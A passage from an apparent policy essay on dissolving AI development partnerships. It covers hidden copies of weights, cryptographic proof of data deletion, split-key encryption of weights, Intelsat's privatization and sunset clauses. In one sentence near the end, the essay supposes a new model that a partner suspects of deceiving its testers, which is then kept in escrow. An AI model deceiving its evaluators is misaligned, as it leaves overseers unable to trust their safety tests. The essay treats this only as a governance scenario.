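After a buyout, as after a tribunal's order to delete, B may still have a hidden copy. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (2026), a paper on privacy tests for trained models, counts weights among the releases that nobody can withdraw, even when the recipient is a known partner. Inspecting B's premises would help only a little. If A thinks there is a 50% chance that B has hidden a copy, and inspectors would find 20% of hidden copies, a clean inspection lowers the chance to

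(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5) = 0.4 / 0.9,

or about 44%.

Cryptography can prove some narrow claims about a model. Suppose co-owner B leaves and wants co-owner A to remove hospital data from the model that A keeps. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) describes systems that can prove the removal without revealing the weights, though they require a lot of computation. In one of these systems, users have to check every later update in case the data return, and nothing proves that the corrected model is the one in service. Tamper-proof records of each version would make it harder to substitute another model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends such records, but warns that today's secure hardware may not be good enough for checks between states.

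Deletion is more likely to work if the partners plan for it before training starts. They can keep the weights encrypted everywhere outside secure machines and split the key so that unlocking them requires a part from each partner. If partner B leaves, the machines can re-encrypt one copy with a new key for partner A, and A can then destroy its part of the old key. Any encrypted copy B kept becomes useless, so A doesn't have to trust B to delete it. As with any split-key scheme, this fails if anyone ever took an unencrypted copy.

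If B secretly kept a copy of the model and used it to sell a similar service, A could compare how the two models answer thousands of unusual questions, although further training might disguise the resemblance. A copy used only inside B's own business would be much harder to detect.

A copy without updates soon falls behind newer models and loses some of its commercial value. The safety risk falls much less, because a model that can help an amateur make a biological weapon can still do so after its owners have stopped selling it. Partners should therefore rely on deletion to protect the buyout price for a year or two, but not to contain a dangerous capability.

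### Planned endings

Intelsat's members ended their partnership in 2001 by turning it into a private company, in which they received shares. A small intergovernmental body remained to supervise the company's public service duties. By then regional satellites and fibre-optic cables had taken much of the business. Competition had also forced down prices in rich countries, and because Intelsat had to charge the same prices everywhere, poor countries paid less too. Forethought reports that developed countries no longer supported the arrangement, and that the United States had less interest in winning goodwill through satellites after the Cold War.

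Privatization avoided several difficulties that a buyout between governments would have caused. No member had to buy out the others, the satellites kept working, and a state that wanted to leave could sell its shares. Privatization was possible largely because satellite communication had become an ordinary business. If AI grows more important to national security, governments will be less willing to let shares in a shared system trade freely.

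A review clause makes partners reconsider their terms at a set time, and a sunset clause ends the agreement or one of its terms on a set date unless they renew it. Intelsat's interim agreements of 1964 had an unusually good review clause. Intelsat's governing committee had to report on the alternatives, and the United States then had to convene a conference. The new terms had to protect members' investments, keep the system open and give every member a part in making policy. The old terms stayed in force during the talks, so nobody could shut down the system to get a better deal, but the United States also had little reason to hurry.

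A fixed end date can also discourage cooperation long before it arrives. In the earlier example of repeated investment, each partner earns 2 a year while both invest, and one that holds back earns 3 once and nothing afterwards. In a known final year, a partner that holds back has no future earnings to lose, so neither invests. Both can foresee this, so they have no future cooperation to protect in the year before either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. Without a fixed end date, cooperation can survive if the partnership has at least a one-in-three chance of continuing each year. An annual renewal is therefore better than a fixed end date, provided the notice period is short.

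A sunset clause should end the joint business but not its safety rules. If a ban on publishing the weights ended with the partnership, either partner could publish them the next day. The ban, the security standards and the duty to report thefts should bind anyone who still has a copy, including a later buyer.

A and B might agree that neither can leave voluntarily for two years. After that, either could ask to separate, and A, as the operator, would have to open its records to B's valuers. Each would then take a copy of the last version that their tester had cleared, and if one had contributed much more than the other, the smaller contributor would compensate it. The new model, which B suspects of deceiving its testers, would stay in escrow. If the tester later cleared it, both would receive it on the same day. Otherwise it would stay there, and A would lose money on a model that may be harmless.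 A should ask for a lower share of the joint costs in return, and B should probably agree.
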